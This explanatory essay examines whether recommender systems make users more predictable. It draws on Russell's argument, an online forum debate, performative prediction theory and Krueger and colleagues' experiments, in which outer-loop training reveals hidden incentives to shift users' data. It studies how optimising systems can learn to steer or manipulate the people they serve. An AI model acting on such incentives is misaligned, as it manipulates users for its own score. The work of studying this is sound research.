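# Do recommender systems make their users more predictable, and what would that imply for language models?

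## Recommender systems and the claim that they make users predictable

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show each user, such as the posts in a social feed, the next video, or the products at the top of a shop's page. Large systems usually do this by predicting how the user will respond to each item. The companies that run them judge the results by engagement, meaning responses a platform can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits.

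In 2019 the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that a system scored on how well it predicts its users can raise its score by learning more about them or by changing them into people who are easier to predict. He thought social media algorithms were already changing their users in this way. The same worry applies to language models, which train on what people write and in some cases on how their users react.

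In this debate, a preference is a hidden state of the user that, together with what the system shows, determines what the user chooses. The platform observes only the choices. A preference shift is any change in that state over time, and the system induced the shift if its own choices caused it. Predictability is how low a predictor's error on a user's next action can go, given the user's history. A user can become more predictable without a preference shift, for instance because the platform has stopped offering them much variety.

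### How a recommender works

*An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava et al., 2026) describes LinkedIn's feed, which serves a network of 1.2 billion members and follows the usual steps. Several retrieval programs first gather candidate posts, some from the member's own connections and some from strangers. A ranking model then estimates how likely the member is to linger on each post past a set time, like it, comment on it or share it. A formula weights these probabilities and combines them into one score. LinkedIn sorts the candidates by that score, then adjusts the list with business rules.

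X's (2026) documentation for its For You feed gives such a formula. A post's score is the sum, over all actions, of each action's probability times its weight. X's model predicts fifteen actions. Likes, replies and reposts raise the score, while blocking or muting the author or reporting the post lowers it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like counts 1, a reply 10 and a report −50. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a reply and 0.1% of a report scores 0.1 + 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.25. A more provocative post, with the same chance of a like, twice the chance of a reply and three times the chance of a report, scores 0.35 and ranks higher. People at the company choose the weights, and so choose how much annoyance to accept in exchange for a reply.

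The model learns these probabilities from past behaviour. When a LinkedIn member sees a post, it can become a training example, labelled with the actions the member took. For each action, the model outputs a probability p and receives a penalty, called binary cross-entropy, of −log p if the member took the action and −log(1 − p) if not, so a confident wrong guess is penalised far more than a cautious one. LinkedIn first trained its previous ranker on three weeks of feed data and then updated it every day with new interactions; Hertel and colleagues describe the same routine for its successor. The process is circular, because the feed influences what members do and the model then learns from what they did.

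The successor is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and it processes a member's history as a sequence, much as they process text. Its input is up to 1,000 of the posts the member has recently seen, interleaved with what the member did about each, and it learns by predicting the member's action at every point in that sequence. Because the model takes the raw history as input, LinkedIn's engineers could drop about 80% of the features that the older ranker used, though they had to keep a few, such as a post's existing popularity. In live tests members spent 2.10% more time on the feed and produced 3.52% more likes, comments and reshares, and the model took over most of the feed's traffic. X's engineers went further and removed every hand-engineered feature, leaving a transformer to infer relevance from each user's engagement history.

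YouTube now uses a language model in production for the first step, gathering candidates. He, Heldt and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *PLUM*. They gave every video a "semantic ID", a short string of codes computed from its content, so that related videos get related codes. They took a pre-trained language model, trained it further on watch histories and video descriptions, and then fine-tuned it to generate the ID of the next video a user is likely to engage with. The target in fine-tuning is a video that a user clicked, and a handcrafted reward determines how often each click appears in the training set. Ranking models at Google, Kuaishou and Meta also use semantic IDs (*IDs That Mean Something*, 2026).

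In the notation of *LLM Biases* (2026), a generative recommender of this kind assigns a probability p(i | Hₜ) to each item i, given the user's history Hₜ up to time t. It trains on logged pairs of a history and the next item the user interacted with. On a platform where most viewing starts from recommendations, an earlier version of the recommender usually recommended that next item, so the model learns mostly from choices people made among items that earlier versions had selected.

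### Immediate and long-run objectives

LinkedIn's ranker and YouTube's generator both learn by supervised prediction. The training data record what the user did, and training adjusts the model until its predictions closely match it. The model makes no choices during training. A separate rule, such as sorting by weighted score, turns its predictions into a feed.

A bandit algorithm learns from the results of its own choices. It is named after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must use some pulls to find out which machine pays best. A bandit recommender shows an item, observes the immediate response and updates its estimate of how well that item does with similar users. It occasionally shows an item of uncertain value, because it gets no information about items it never shows. Like the supervised models, it is myopic, meaning that it optimises only the immediate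 response to each output.

Reinforcement learning can optimise over a longer horizon. Russell gives the standard definition in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The designer supplies a reward function and a discount factor, and the system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximises the expected discounted sum of rewards. For rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, that sum is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. Only the immediate response counts when γ = 0, but as γ approaches 1, a click next month counts almost as much as a click now.

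A small example shows why the discount factor matters to Russell's argument. Suppose item A has a 50% chance of a click and doesn't change the user, so every later recommendation also has a 50% chance. Item B has only a 30% chance of a click, but seeing it changes the user, who clicks 70% of the time afterwards. A bandit algorithm always chooses item A. For a planner that values each click at 1 and discounts future clicks by a factor of γ per step, the expected total is 0.5/(1 − γ) for A and 0.3 + 0.7γ/(1 − γ) for B, so B is better when γ exceeds 0.5. At γ = 0.9 the totals are 5 and 6.6. The planner must still learn that B has this effect, which requires data that tracks users after they see B.

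A recommender trained by reinforcement learning does not necessarily plan far ahead. He and colleagues mention a recommender called OneRec, whose developers improved it by reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that scores recommendations. If the reward covers one recommendation at a time, such training is as myopic as a bandit. Only some reinforcement learning systems are long-horizon, meaning that they are trained to maximise responses summed over many future steps. Which platforms use such systems is a separate factual question.

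### Russell's claim, and Zuboff's

Russell made the claim in *Human Compatible* (2019), his book on keeping AI under human control. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes the passage at length. Russell writes that designers typically build content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. He says the solution is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like to click on, because a platform can then feed users items they are likely to click. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. In his account, the algorithm, like any rational entity, learns to modify its environment, in this case the user's mind, to increase its own reward. The consequences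 he names include the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO.

Predictability helps a recommender that maximises clicks only when users reliably click on something the platform can supply. Suppose half of the available posts support one political party. One user clicks on half of all posts, whatever the subject, and another clicks on 90% of the party's posts and 10% of the rest. Both would click on about half the posts in a random feed. But a recommender that chooses the posts can show the partisan user only the party's posts and get clicks on 90% of them, while it can't get more than 50% from the other user. A user who never clicks on anything is also perfectly predictable, but gives the recommender no clicks.

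By this argument, trial and error on clicks would be enough to make users more predictable, provided each trial lasts long enough for a change in the user to affect the score. The software would not need to understand people. Russell said in a talk, reported in Computing's *Social media*, that these algorithms "don't even know that humans exist or have minds".

Russell has repeated the claim in different strengths. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* he writes that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective", which ties the claim to systems that have one. He cites a 2019 Wired opinion piece that he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) summarises its argument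 that reinforcement learning in news feeds, along with bots that amplify targeted messages, has increased political radicalism. This repeats the claim without adding independent evidence. In his 2021 Reith Lectures for the BBC, Russell said that users with more extreme preferences "seemed to be" more predictable, as quoted in the New Statesman (2021).

Shoshana Zuboff had reached a related idea by studying how Google and other technology firms sell advertisers forecasts of human behaviour. In *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, she argues that these firms compete first by collecting more data and then by collecting more varied and intimate data, until they find that the surest way to predict behaviour is to "intervene at its source and shape it". Her examples include a phrase inserted into a Facebook news feed, a BUY button timed to the endorphins at the end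 of a run, and a car engine that shuts down when the driver misses an insurance payment.

Zuboff describes managers and engineers who shape users deliberately, as company policy, and she quotes some of them saying so. In Russell's account, the algorithm learns to do this on its own. Zuboff's cases also mix kinds of influence. The dead car engine, for example, makes the driver's behaviour very predictable without changing the driver's preferences. Her evidence supports the view that firms try to steer behaviour, but it has little bearing on whether a ranker trained on clicks will end up changing what people want.

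### Five premises

Russell's claim runs together several statements that could be true or false separately:

1. Platforms score the system on users' responses, predicted or measured.
2. The system's choices affect users beyond the moment of choice.
3. Some user states produce a better score than others.
4. The training process can find those states and favour choices that lead to them.
5. Real users have moved towards them.

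The first is the most secure. LinkedIn, X and YouTube all describe systems of this kind, although the systems are scored at more than one level. LinkedIn trained its ranker only to predict accurately, but judged it in live tests by time spent and by likes, comments and reshares. If users become easier to predict, the training loss falls, but the live test results improve only if users also become more active.

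Recommendations plausibly affect people in some way, since television and newspapers do too, but it is an open question whether they change preferences or only supply information, and how large the effect is. The partisan in the example above scores better than other users, but whether politically extreme people really are easier to predict is an empirical question. The premise about training is the most technical, and it depends on the difference between myopic and long-horizon systems. Only data on people can establish the last premise.

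If the first four hold, a platform has an incentive to change its users and the means to do so, but we would still need evidence that any users have changed. Users may also have changed in the way Russell describes without any training process having favoured the change.

### The simpler explanation

That last possibility was the main point of dispute in a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum in April and May 2021. zdgroff, who opened the thread, accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would change its users but doubted that the systems of the day did. Changing people is hard, so zdgroff argued that any accuracy a platform gained by it would be negligible compared with the noise in the data and the gain from showing people what they already want to see. zdgroff also warned against confusing preferences with information. Someone who discovers a new YouTube channel may go on to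 watch many of its videos, and an algorithm has an incentive to bring about the discovery, but the viewer's tastes may be the same as before.

A commenter called reallyeli asked why anyone should prefer Russell's explanation to a simpler one, in which people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, which makes them more radical and leads them to click on more of it. In this account, radicalisation is a by-product of maximising clicks. zdgroff agreed that this explanation was simpler and could not see why Russell rejected it. The Leibniz Institute for Media Research has since applied similar reasoning to X in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. It argues that the ranking model favours populist and right-wing posts because the model learned from reactions, and emotional content, insults and disinformation quickly draw them. This argument does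 not depend on users changing.

Evidence that users of a platform grow more extreme does not settle the disagreement between Russell and reallyeli, since both expect this to happen. SamClarke wondered whether the difference mattered, since training keeps whichever model minimises the loss, and if changing users is a good way to do that, what the algorithm "intends" is irrelevant. reallyeli replied by asking whether training would still have selected a model that shows as much extreme content if that content did not make people's views more predictable. reallyeli guessed that it would, because extreme content gets clicks in the short term anyway. For a supervised ranker like LinkedIn's, the guess looks right, at least within one round of training, since the loss depends only on the response to the post on the screen. Another commenter, nora, agreed with Russell. She argued that the pressure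 to change preferences is strong if they are malleable and the algorithms are strong enough to detect this, and she thought both conditions probably held.

The thread also contains two proposed experiments. zdgroff suggested exposing one group of people to a recommender, keeping another group away from it, then putting both in the same environment to see whether the first had become more predictable. This would test whether recommenders change people, but reallyeli objected that it would not show why. The other proposal was to offer the algorithm two items, one with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that polarises the people who click on it. This is close to the choice between items A and B above. A system that responds only to immediate clicks takes the first item every time, so if a system keeps picking the second, the by-product explanation fails for that system.

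In 2021 it was unclear whether any deployed recommender could pass over an immediate click. Flodorner, another participant, pointed to a paper on Facebook's experiments with deep reinforcement learning for its notifications. The method allows for some planning, and if the features describing a user's state were causally connected to the user's preferences, the system had at least a theoretical incentive to change those preferences. But the paper's analysis of the experiments was not detailed enough for Flodorner to tell whether a myopic bandit would have done just as well.

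## Two ways to predict well: learning about users and changing them

Russell's claim assumes that a system can improve its predictions by changing the people it predicts. Economists had already debated a related possibility. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern wrote that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast with enough authority would alter the activity it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a forecaster can allow for this effect. If the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, then the graph of outcome against forecast is an unbroken line from the left side of a square to the right. That line must meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal, so the forecast at that point comes true even after publication. *Performative Prediction: Past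 and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the modern theory back to this argument.

Performative prediction occurs when a deployed model changes the outcomes it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gave machine learning a formal framework for it. In one example from the paper, a bank charges high interest to applicants its model rates as risky, which makes them more likely to default.

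### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the data come from the same source whatever model a company deploys. Perdomo and colleagues drop that assumption. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is then the expected loss of model θ on the data that another model, φ, produces. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

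PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, where each model is scored on the data it produces. It is performatively stable if no other model does better on the data this model produced, so that retraining on those data returns the same model.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that when the system predicts a click with probability q, the user clicks with probability p = 0.3 + 0.5q. This could happen because the platform gives prominent places to posts with high predictions, and people click more on prominent posts. The loss is the squared error, (1 − q)² after a click and q² otherwise. If the system starts by predicting 0.2, the user clicks 40% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.4, which raises the click rate to 50%. Further retraining raises the prediction to 0.5, then 0.55, and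 so on towards 0.6. It settles there because a user for whom the system predicts 0.6 does click 60% of the time. The expected loss at that point is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24.

If the system predicts 1, the click rate rises to 0.8. The prediction is then wrong one time in five, with a loss of 1 each time, so the expected loss is 0.20. This is lower than the loss at the stable point, and it is the lowest possible because the performative risk in this example is 0.3 − 0.1q. Retraining stops at 0.6, so it never reaches this minimum.

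Retraining converged in this case because the user did not react too strongly. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general condition for this. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as a model moves away from the best one for given data. The smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. If two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most βεd, and the two retrained models are at most (εβ/γ)d apart. If ε < γ/β, each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to a single stable point by at most εβ/γ, which is less than 1. In the example, ε is 0.5 and β and γ are both 2, so the distance to 0.6 halves each time.

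Without any one of the theorem's assumptions, there are cases where retraining never converges. For example, if users react against predictions so that p = 1 − q, a system that starts at 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8 forever, although 0.5 would be stable. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks such as LinkedIn's ranker, because their loss lacks the required curvature in the parameters. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report that Mofakhami and colleagues obtained convergence under weaker assumptions by measuring sensitivity in terms of predictions instead of parameters.

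Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data that a company collects at a stable point give it no reason to doubt its model. In the example, the system raised the user's click rate from 40% to 60% between the first deployment and the stable point. This made the user no easier to predict, because a 60% click rate is exactly as hard to predict as a 40% one. The loss fell from 0.28 to 0.24 only because the prediction came to match the behaviour. Plain retraining can therefore change people without making them more predictable, much as reallyeli argues against Russell in the by-product account.

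### The steering term

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, split the performative risk into two parts. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The equation is true by definition, since the two Risk(θ, D(φ)) terms cancel, but it is useful because it separates two ways to lower error. Risk(θ, D(φ)) is the candidate's loss on people as they behave now, and a company that lowers it is learning. The bracket is the change in that loss once people respond to the candidate. A company that makes the bracket negative is steering, which means it lowers error by changing the population.

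Suppose the system in the example has settled at 0.6 and the candidate predicts 1. On the user's current behaviour, the candidate's loss is 0.40, compared with 0.24 for the existing system, so any training procedure that uses only the existing data would not select it. After deployment, its loss falls to 0.20, below 0.24, because the steering term of −0.20 more than offsets the learning term of 0.16. Retraining would undo this gain. The user would now click 80% of the time, so the next model would predict 0.8, the one after that 0.7, and the system would drift back to 0.6.

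The optimum lies at a more predictable population because learning can remove only some kinds of error. *How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) starts from the standard decomposition of expected squared error into noise, squared bias and variance. Better algorithms and more data reduce bias and variance but not noise, because statisticians treat the outcomes as given. For a user who clicks with probability p, the noise is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. A platform that pushes behaviour towards its predictions can reduce the noise as well. At the stable point in the example, the whole loss of 0.24 is noise. Predicting 1 cuts the noise to 0.16 and adds 0.04 of bias, so the total loss falls to 0.20 even though the prediction is now further from the user's actual click probability.

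With more than one kind of user, steering can drive the groups apart. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a feature X equals +1 for one group and −1 for the other, the outcome has probability ½ + μX + εθX, and the model predicts ½ + θX. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). Suppose μ and ε are both 0.2 and the outcome is a click on a political post. Without the model's influence, the two groups click 70% and 30% of the time. At the stable point, the rates are 75% and 25%. The optimal model predicts about 83% and 17%, which is more extreme than the rates that result, about 77% and 23%. This fits Russell's description of people becoming more extreme and easier to predict. But the loss only falls from 0.1875 at the stable point to about 0.1833 at the optimal one, which fits zdgroff's view that a platform would gain little accuracy by changing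 people.

Perdomo and colleagues show that the gap between the stable and optimal models is small when influence is weak. A platform whose predictions hardly affect anyone therefore has almost nothing to gain by steering. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data, the gap is at most 2Lε/γ. In the single-user example, where L is 1, this bound is 0.5 and the actual gap is 0.4.

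### How a company could find the optimum

A company can check whether a model is stable by retraining it on current data and seeing whether it changes. In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that no such check exists for optimality, because it requires knowing how every other model would do on the data that it would produce. Hardt and colleagues describe how a company can learn some of this by running randomised experiments or building an explicit model of how people respond. An A/B test shows different versions of a system to different groups of users and scores each version on behaviour it has already influenced, so the scores include the steering term that training misses. If a platform tested predictions of 0.6 and 1 and judged them on accuracy, the prediction of 1 would score higher. LinkedIn's live tests have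 the same form but measure time and engagement, so any steering they reward is of a different kind.

A company can use the data it already has to avoid trying every model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an algorithm by Jagadeesan and colleagues that computes how each untried model would do on current data, then allows for the largest change in loss that deploying it could cause. In the example, where the system currently predicts 0.6, a model that predicts 0 has a loss of 0.60 on current data, and users' response can lower that by at most 0.30. The resulting loss of 0.30 would still be worse than the current model's 0.24, so the company can discard this model without deploying it. For a model that predicts 1, the loss could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.60, so the company would have to deploy it to find out whether it does better.

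This kind of search also depends on how long the trials last. The basic framework assumes that people have no memory, so the same model produces the same data whenever a company deploys it. A lasting change in a user's preferences violates that assumption. Gavin Brown, Shlomi Hod and Iden Kalemaj introduced a version in which the data depend on all the models deployed so far. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of music platforms, where playlists influence what people later listen to and the influence accumulates over successive models.

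Steering increases prediction loss at first if users respond gradually. Suppose that in each round of the example, the click rate moves only halfway from its old value towards 0.3 + 0.5q. A system that switches from predicting 0.6 to predicting 1 then has losses of 0.30, 0.25, 0.225, 0.2125 and 0.206 in the first five rounds. If it had kept predicting 0.6, its loss would have been 0.24 per round. The switch therefore does worse for two rounds, and its total loss becomes lower only in the fifth. In a test that ended after one round, the switch would look like a mistake.

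In this framework, D(θ) records what people do after a deployment, but not why. Their behaviour may change because their tastes have changed or because the platform has shown them different posts. In the prominence example, the user clicks more even though their preferences are the same as before. So proving that a system can gain by steering users doesn't prove that it can gain by changing what they want. Research on auto-induced distributional shift, where a system's outputs change its own input data, leaves the same question open.

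### Predictable, easy to satisfy, profitable

Russell's passage moves from predictable users to users who click, and then to revenue, but these are separate targets. Predictability concerns only the predictor's error. A user is easy to satisfy if the platform can readily supply items they respond to, and profitable if those responses earn more than they cost.

In an invented example, three users each see 100 posts. Advertisers pay 1 cent for each click from the first two users and 5 cents for each click from the third, who is shopping for something expensive.

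| User's click rate | Lowest possible squared error | Clicks | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 10 cents |
| 90% | 0.09 | 90 | 90 cents |
| 50% | 0.25 | 50 | 250 cents |

An accuracy score ranks the users who click 10% and 90% of the time equally, and both well above the third user, whose clicks are the hardest to predict. An engagement score ranks the 90% user first. If clicks from the 10% and 90% users are worth the same, only the 90% user is worth having. A revenue score ranks the third user first.

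In the click example, a prediction of 1 gave both the lowest loss and the highest click rate. With a slightly lower baseline, so that p = 0.2 + 0.5q, accuracy and engagement conflict. Retraining now settles at 0.4, with a loss of 0.24 as before, but the most accurate choice is to predict 0, which lowers the click rate to 0.2 and the loss to 0.20. A recommender that steered for accuracy alone would therefore make this user click less, while one that steered for clicks would still give posts the most prominent treatment and raise the click rate to 0.7. Prediction by itself drives users towards ever more clicking only if they already lean that way.

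Hardt and colleagues note that the distinction between learning and steering applies to any objective, including engagement. Item B in the earlier example steers for engagement by giving up some immediate clicks so that the user clicks more later. The user's click rate rises from 50% to 70%. As a side effect, the noise falls from 0.25 to 0.21, but the planner gains nothing from this.

When a company sells predictions, its profit depends more directly on their accuracy. Shmueli and Tafti give the example of a Google Analytics service that estimates how likely a visitor is to buy something in the next seven days. More accurate predictions are worth more to the businesses that use them, so a platform has a reason to make its predictions come true. Shmueli and Tafti quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who said that when Facebook predicts a customer will leave a brand, the company has "a financial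 interest in making it true". But the buyer may want to prevent the predicted outcome. In their extreme hypothetical case, a stress-reduction app buys predictions of which users face a mental health crisis. The app's makers want to help the people at high risk, but the platform can achieve a low error by letting those people get worse, or by making them worse. Shmueli and Tafti offer no evidence that any platform has done this.

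Their analysis also suggests that a customer might not get the accuracy it paid for. The platform's measured error reflects its own efforts to push behaviour towards the prediction, and may not carry over when the customer acts on the prediction in some other way.

Even a prediction that always comes true can be worthless as a goal. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect the outcome, but that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. In the extreme case where a user's click rate always equals the prediction, predictions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 all come true and all are stable. Requiring predictions to match outcomes therefore gives no basis for choosing between a user who rarely clicks and one who clicks almost every time.

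### How much power a platform has to steer

Hardt and colleagues propose performative power as a measure of how far a firm could steer people, whether or not it wants to. For each action open to the firm, such as deploying a particular ranking model, they consider how far each person's data would move from its present state and average that distance over everyone. Performative power P is the largest of these averages.

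They then show that P limits the gain from steering. If a company trains a model on past data, the model's performative risk is at most 4LP above the optimal model's, where L is again the largest change in the loss per unit of change in the data. If P is zero, a company can do no better than learn from the data it has. The bound is much less informative for a powerful company. At the stable point in the click example, the system could move the click rate by at most 0.3, by predicting 0. The bound then allows a gain of up to 1.2, although the largest possible loss is 1 and the actual gain is 0.04.

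Competition reduces this power in their models. In one model, people adapt their own features to get a favourable decision, as video makers might change their videos to rank higher. A monopoly that can personalise its decisions has the most power, and if two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. In another model, many firms share users at random and each tries to optimise its performative risk. As the number of firms grows, the outcome approaches a stable point, while firms that collude reach the optimum that a monopolist would choose. In the click example, the prediction is 0.6 at the stable point and 1 at the monopolist's optimum. Real platforms are not perfect substitutes, since people can't easily take their friends or viewing history with them, so these results show the direction of the effect but little about its size.

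The one empirical estimate in the paper comes from search advertising. Narayanan and Kalyanam found that moving an advertisement from the second position to the first adds 0.0048 clicks each time it appears, against an average of 0.0233 in the second position, an increase of about 21%. Hardt and colleagues prove that an effect of this kind is a lower bound on performative power, provided that what one person sees doesn't affect what another clicks. The estimate measures the immediate effect of placement, not whether anyone's preferences changed. Hardt and colleagues also stress that power and harm are different, and that an argument from one to the other needs further premises.

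A platform may also find it easier to steer the people who make the content. Hardt and colleagues suggest that it could make viewers more predictable by rewarding video makers for consistency. This would work by making the videos more uniform, without changing viewers' tastes.

### Changing people and learning about them

The click prediction is self-fulfilling because a higher prediction leads to more clicks. Other predictions are self-negating, meaning that people's reactions make them wrong. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who jam a small country road after their navigation system rates it as fastest. A recommender could have either effect, since people may click on whatever is at the top or tire of a topic the system keeps offering.

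Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, ask what we can learn about others from a model trained on some people when both groups react to it. They imagine a mapping company that tests a routing model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it to the whole Bay Area. In the worst case, the San Francisco drivers trust the app and make its predictions come true, while drivers elsewhere do the opposite of what it predicts. The test results then look excellent, but the model fails on release. A platform that piloted a new recommender on its most devoted users could be misled in the same way.

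Rodemann and colleagues' main result is an upper limit on how much worse the model can do on the whole population than the best available model. Suppose that at most m of the n people in the training sample react in any round of retraining. The limit includes the usual sampling error, which shrinks as n grows, and a second term that rises with the share m/n. For a fixed number of rounds, the limit goes to zero in large samples only if m/n does too. The second term grows exponentially with the number of rounds if the data respond strongly to the model and the model to the data, and it levels off if these responses are weak. They call this a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it.

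They illustrate it with German labour market records. One cohort contains 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, and the model predicts who will stay unemployed, so that job centres can offer training to those at high risk. Within 14 days, 1,816 of them, or about 3%, had changed in at least one recorded feature. With 95% confidence, the model's logistic loss on the population exceeds its training loss by at most 0.30, where a model that always predicts 50% has a loss of 0.69. Sampling accounts for 0.01 of that limit and the people who changed for 0.29. These are worst-case limits, and the real gap may be much smaller. They present this only as an illustration, because the records don't include the predictions that job centres actually used.

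For a platform, the trade-off means that steering users has a drawback that accuracy on current users does not measure. The more the system changes its users, the less the platform can learn from their data about people it has not yet reached, or about how the same users would behave under another model. The same concern arises when a language model's output gets into its successors' training data. Rodemann and colleagues show that the model trained before anyone reacted has the best guarantee on the population, and that the later, affected samples still help to estimate how strongly the population will react to it. They advise deploying that first model and using the records of people's reactions to measure its influence.

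## When a system acts on the incentive to change its users

The click example showed that steering users can produce a gain that plain retraining never finds. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines which learning algorithms find such gains.

They use the term auto-induced distributional shift for any change in a system's input data that the system's own outputs cause. If a crash predictor learns from summer driving and then meets snowy roads, its data have shifted, but the predictor did not cause the shift. A collision alarm does cause a shift when drivers respond to it by braking in time, so the term covers welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones.

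A recommender can shift its data in two ways. Let x be the type of user who visits and y the article that the user clicks. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of people who use the service. For example, a news outlet that runs inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones. Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), what a given type of user clicks. Krueger and colleagues cite experiments in which people who had seen a fake news story once later found it more believable, and they presume that these people become more interested in such stories. Russell's claim concerns concept shift. But a system scored on accuracy can also do better by losing the users it predicts badly, which makes its audience more predictable without changing anyone in it.

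### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger and colleagues distinguish whether an incentive is present, revealed or pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is revealed to a particular learner if that learner, given enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour more often than chance; otherwise it is hidden. A learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way.

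Machine learning often depends on hiding incentives. A model would score better if it memorised the answers in the test set, so researchers keep the test set out of training. Similarly, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away users who are harder to predict than others. This incentive is hidden from a myopic algorithm, which doesn't account for how its choices affect who comes back. It is exposed when a process compares several versions of the algorithm over a longer period. Even then, the versions might not act on it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which recommendations drive people away, or because other improvements raise the score more.

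The steering results in the previous section show only that an incentive can be present. Russell's argument also depends on the incentive being revealed to the learner. That is hard to judge by watching a deployed system, because a learner can fail to pursue a revealed incentive through bad luck or a lack of data or capacity. Krueger and colleagues therefore built "unit tests", tasks so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it.

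### The supervised test

The first task has no inputs. At each step the learner predicts two numbers, ŷ₁ and ŷ₂, and then receives the true values y₁ and y₂, which are random with mean zero. The variance of y₂ is always 1. The variance of y₁ is sσ², where s is a hidden state equal to 0 or 1. The loss is the squared error, so the best prediction for any single step is zero for both numbers. However, if ŷ₂ is above 0.5, the next state is 0, so y₁ has no variance at that step.

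Raising ŷ₂ from 0 to just above 0.5 adds slightly more than 0.25 in squared bias to the current loss and removes σ² from the loss at the next step. With σ² = 1, a learner that always predicts zero has an expected loss of 2 per step, and one that keeps ŷ₂ just above 0.5 has an expected loss of about 1.25. Krueger and colleagues intend the learner to predict zero, and count it as failing to the extent that it predicts above 0.5.

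Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts each prediction to lower the current loss. The expected slope of that loss with respect to ŷ₂ is 2ŷ₂, so on average training moves ŷ₂ towards zero. This calculation leaves out the prediction's effect on the next state, so the incentive stays hidden.

Krueger and colleagues then put the same learner inside an outer loop, a process that selects among trained models or settings by their results over a longer period. They used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including everything they have learned, and then randomly perturbs the learning rate. Learners are ranked by their loss on the last step of the interval. A learner whose ŷ₂ has risen above 0.5 by chance has an easier y₁ to predict on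 the next step, so it is more likely to be copied.

### The prisoner's dilemma test

In the second task, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both its current move and its previous one.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
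| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the agent did before, defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating now but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates earns 0. A planner with discount factor γ does better by cooperating when γ exceeds 0.5, the same threshold as in the choice between items A and B.

Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0, which means only immediate reward counts, so the agent should defect. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects. The basic learner uses REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely in proportion to the reward that follows them.

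Without an outer loop, the learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training they often failed, although the score and the inner learning algorithm were unchanged. Large populations and short intervals made failure more common. A large population is more likely to include a learner that strays into the non-myopic behaviour, and a short interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

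### Two causes of failure

One cause is the outer loop's longer time-scale. If the outer loop scores learners after ten steps, the score can reflect an effect that arrives at step two, even if each learner optimises one step at a time. To isolate this cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over the last T steps. The agents cooperated only when T was greater than 1.

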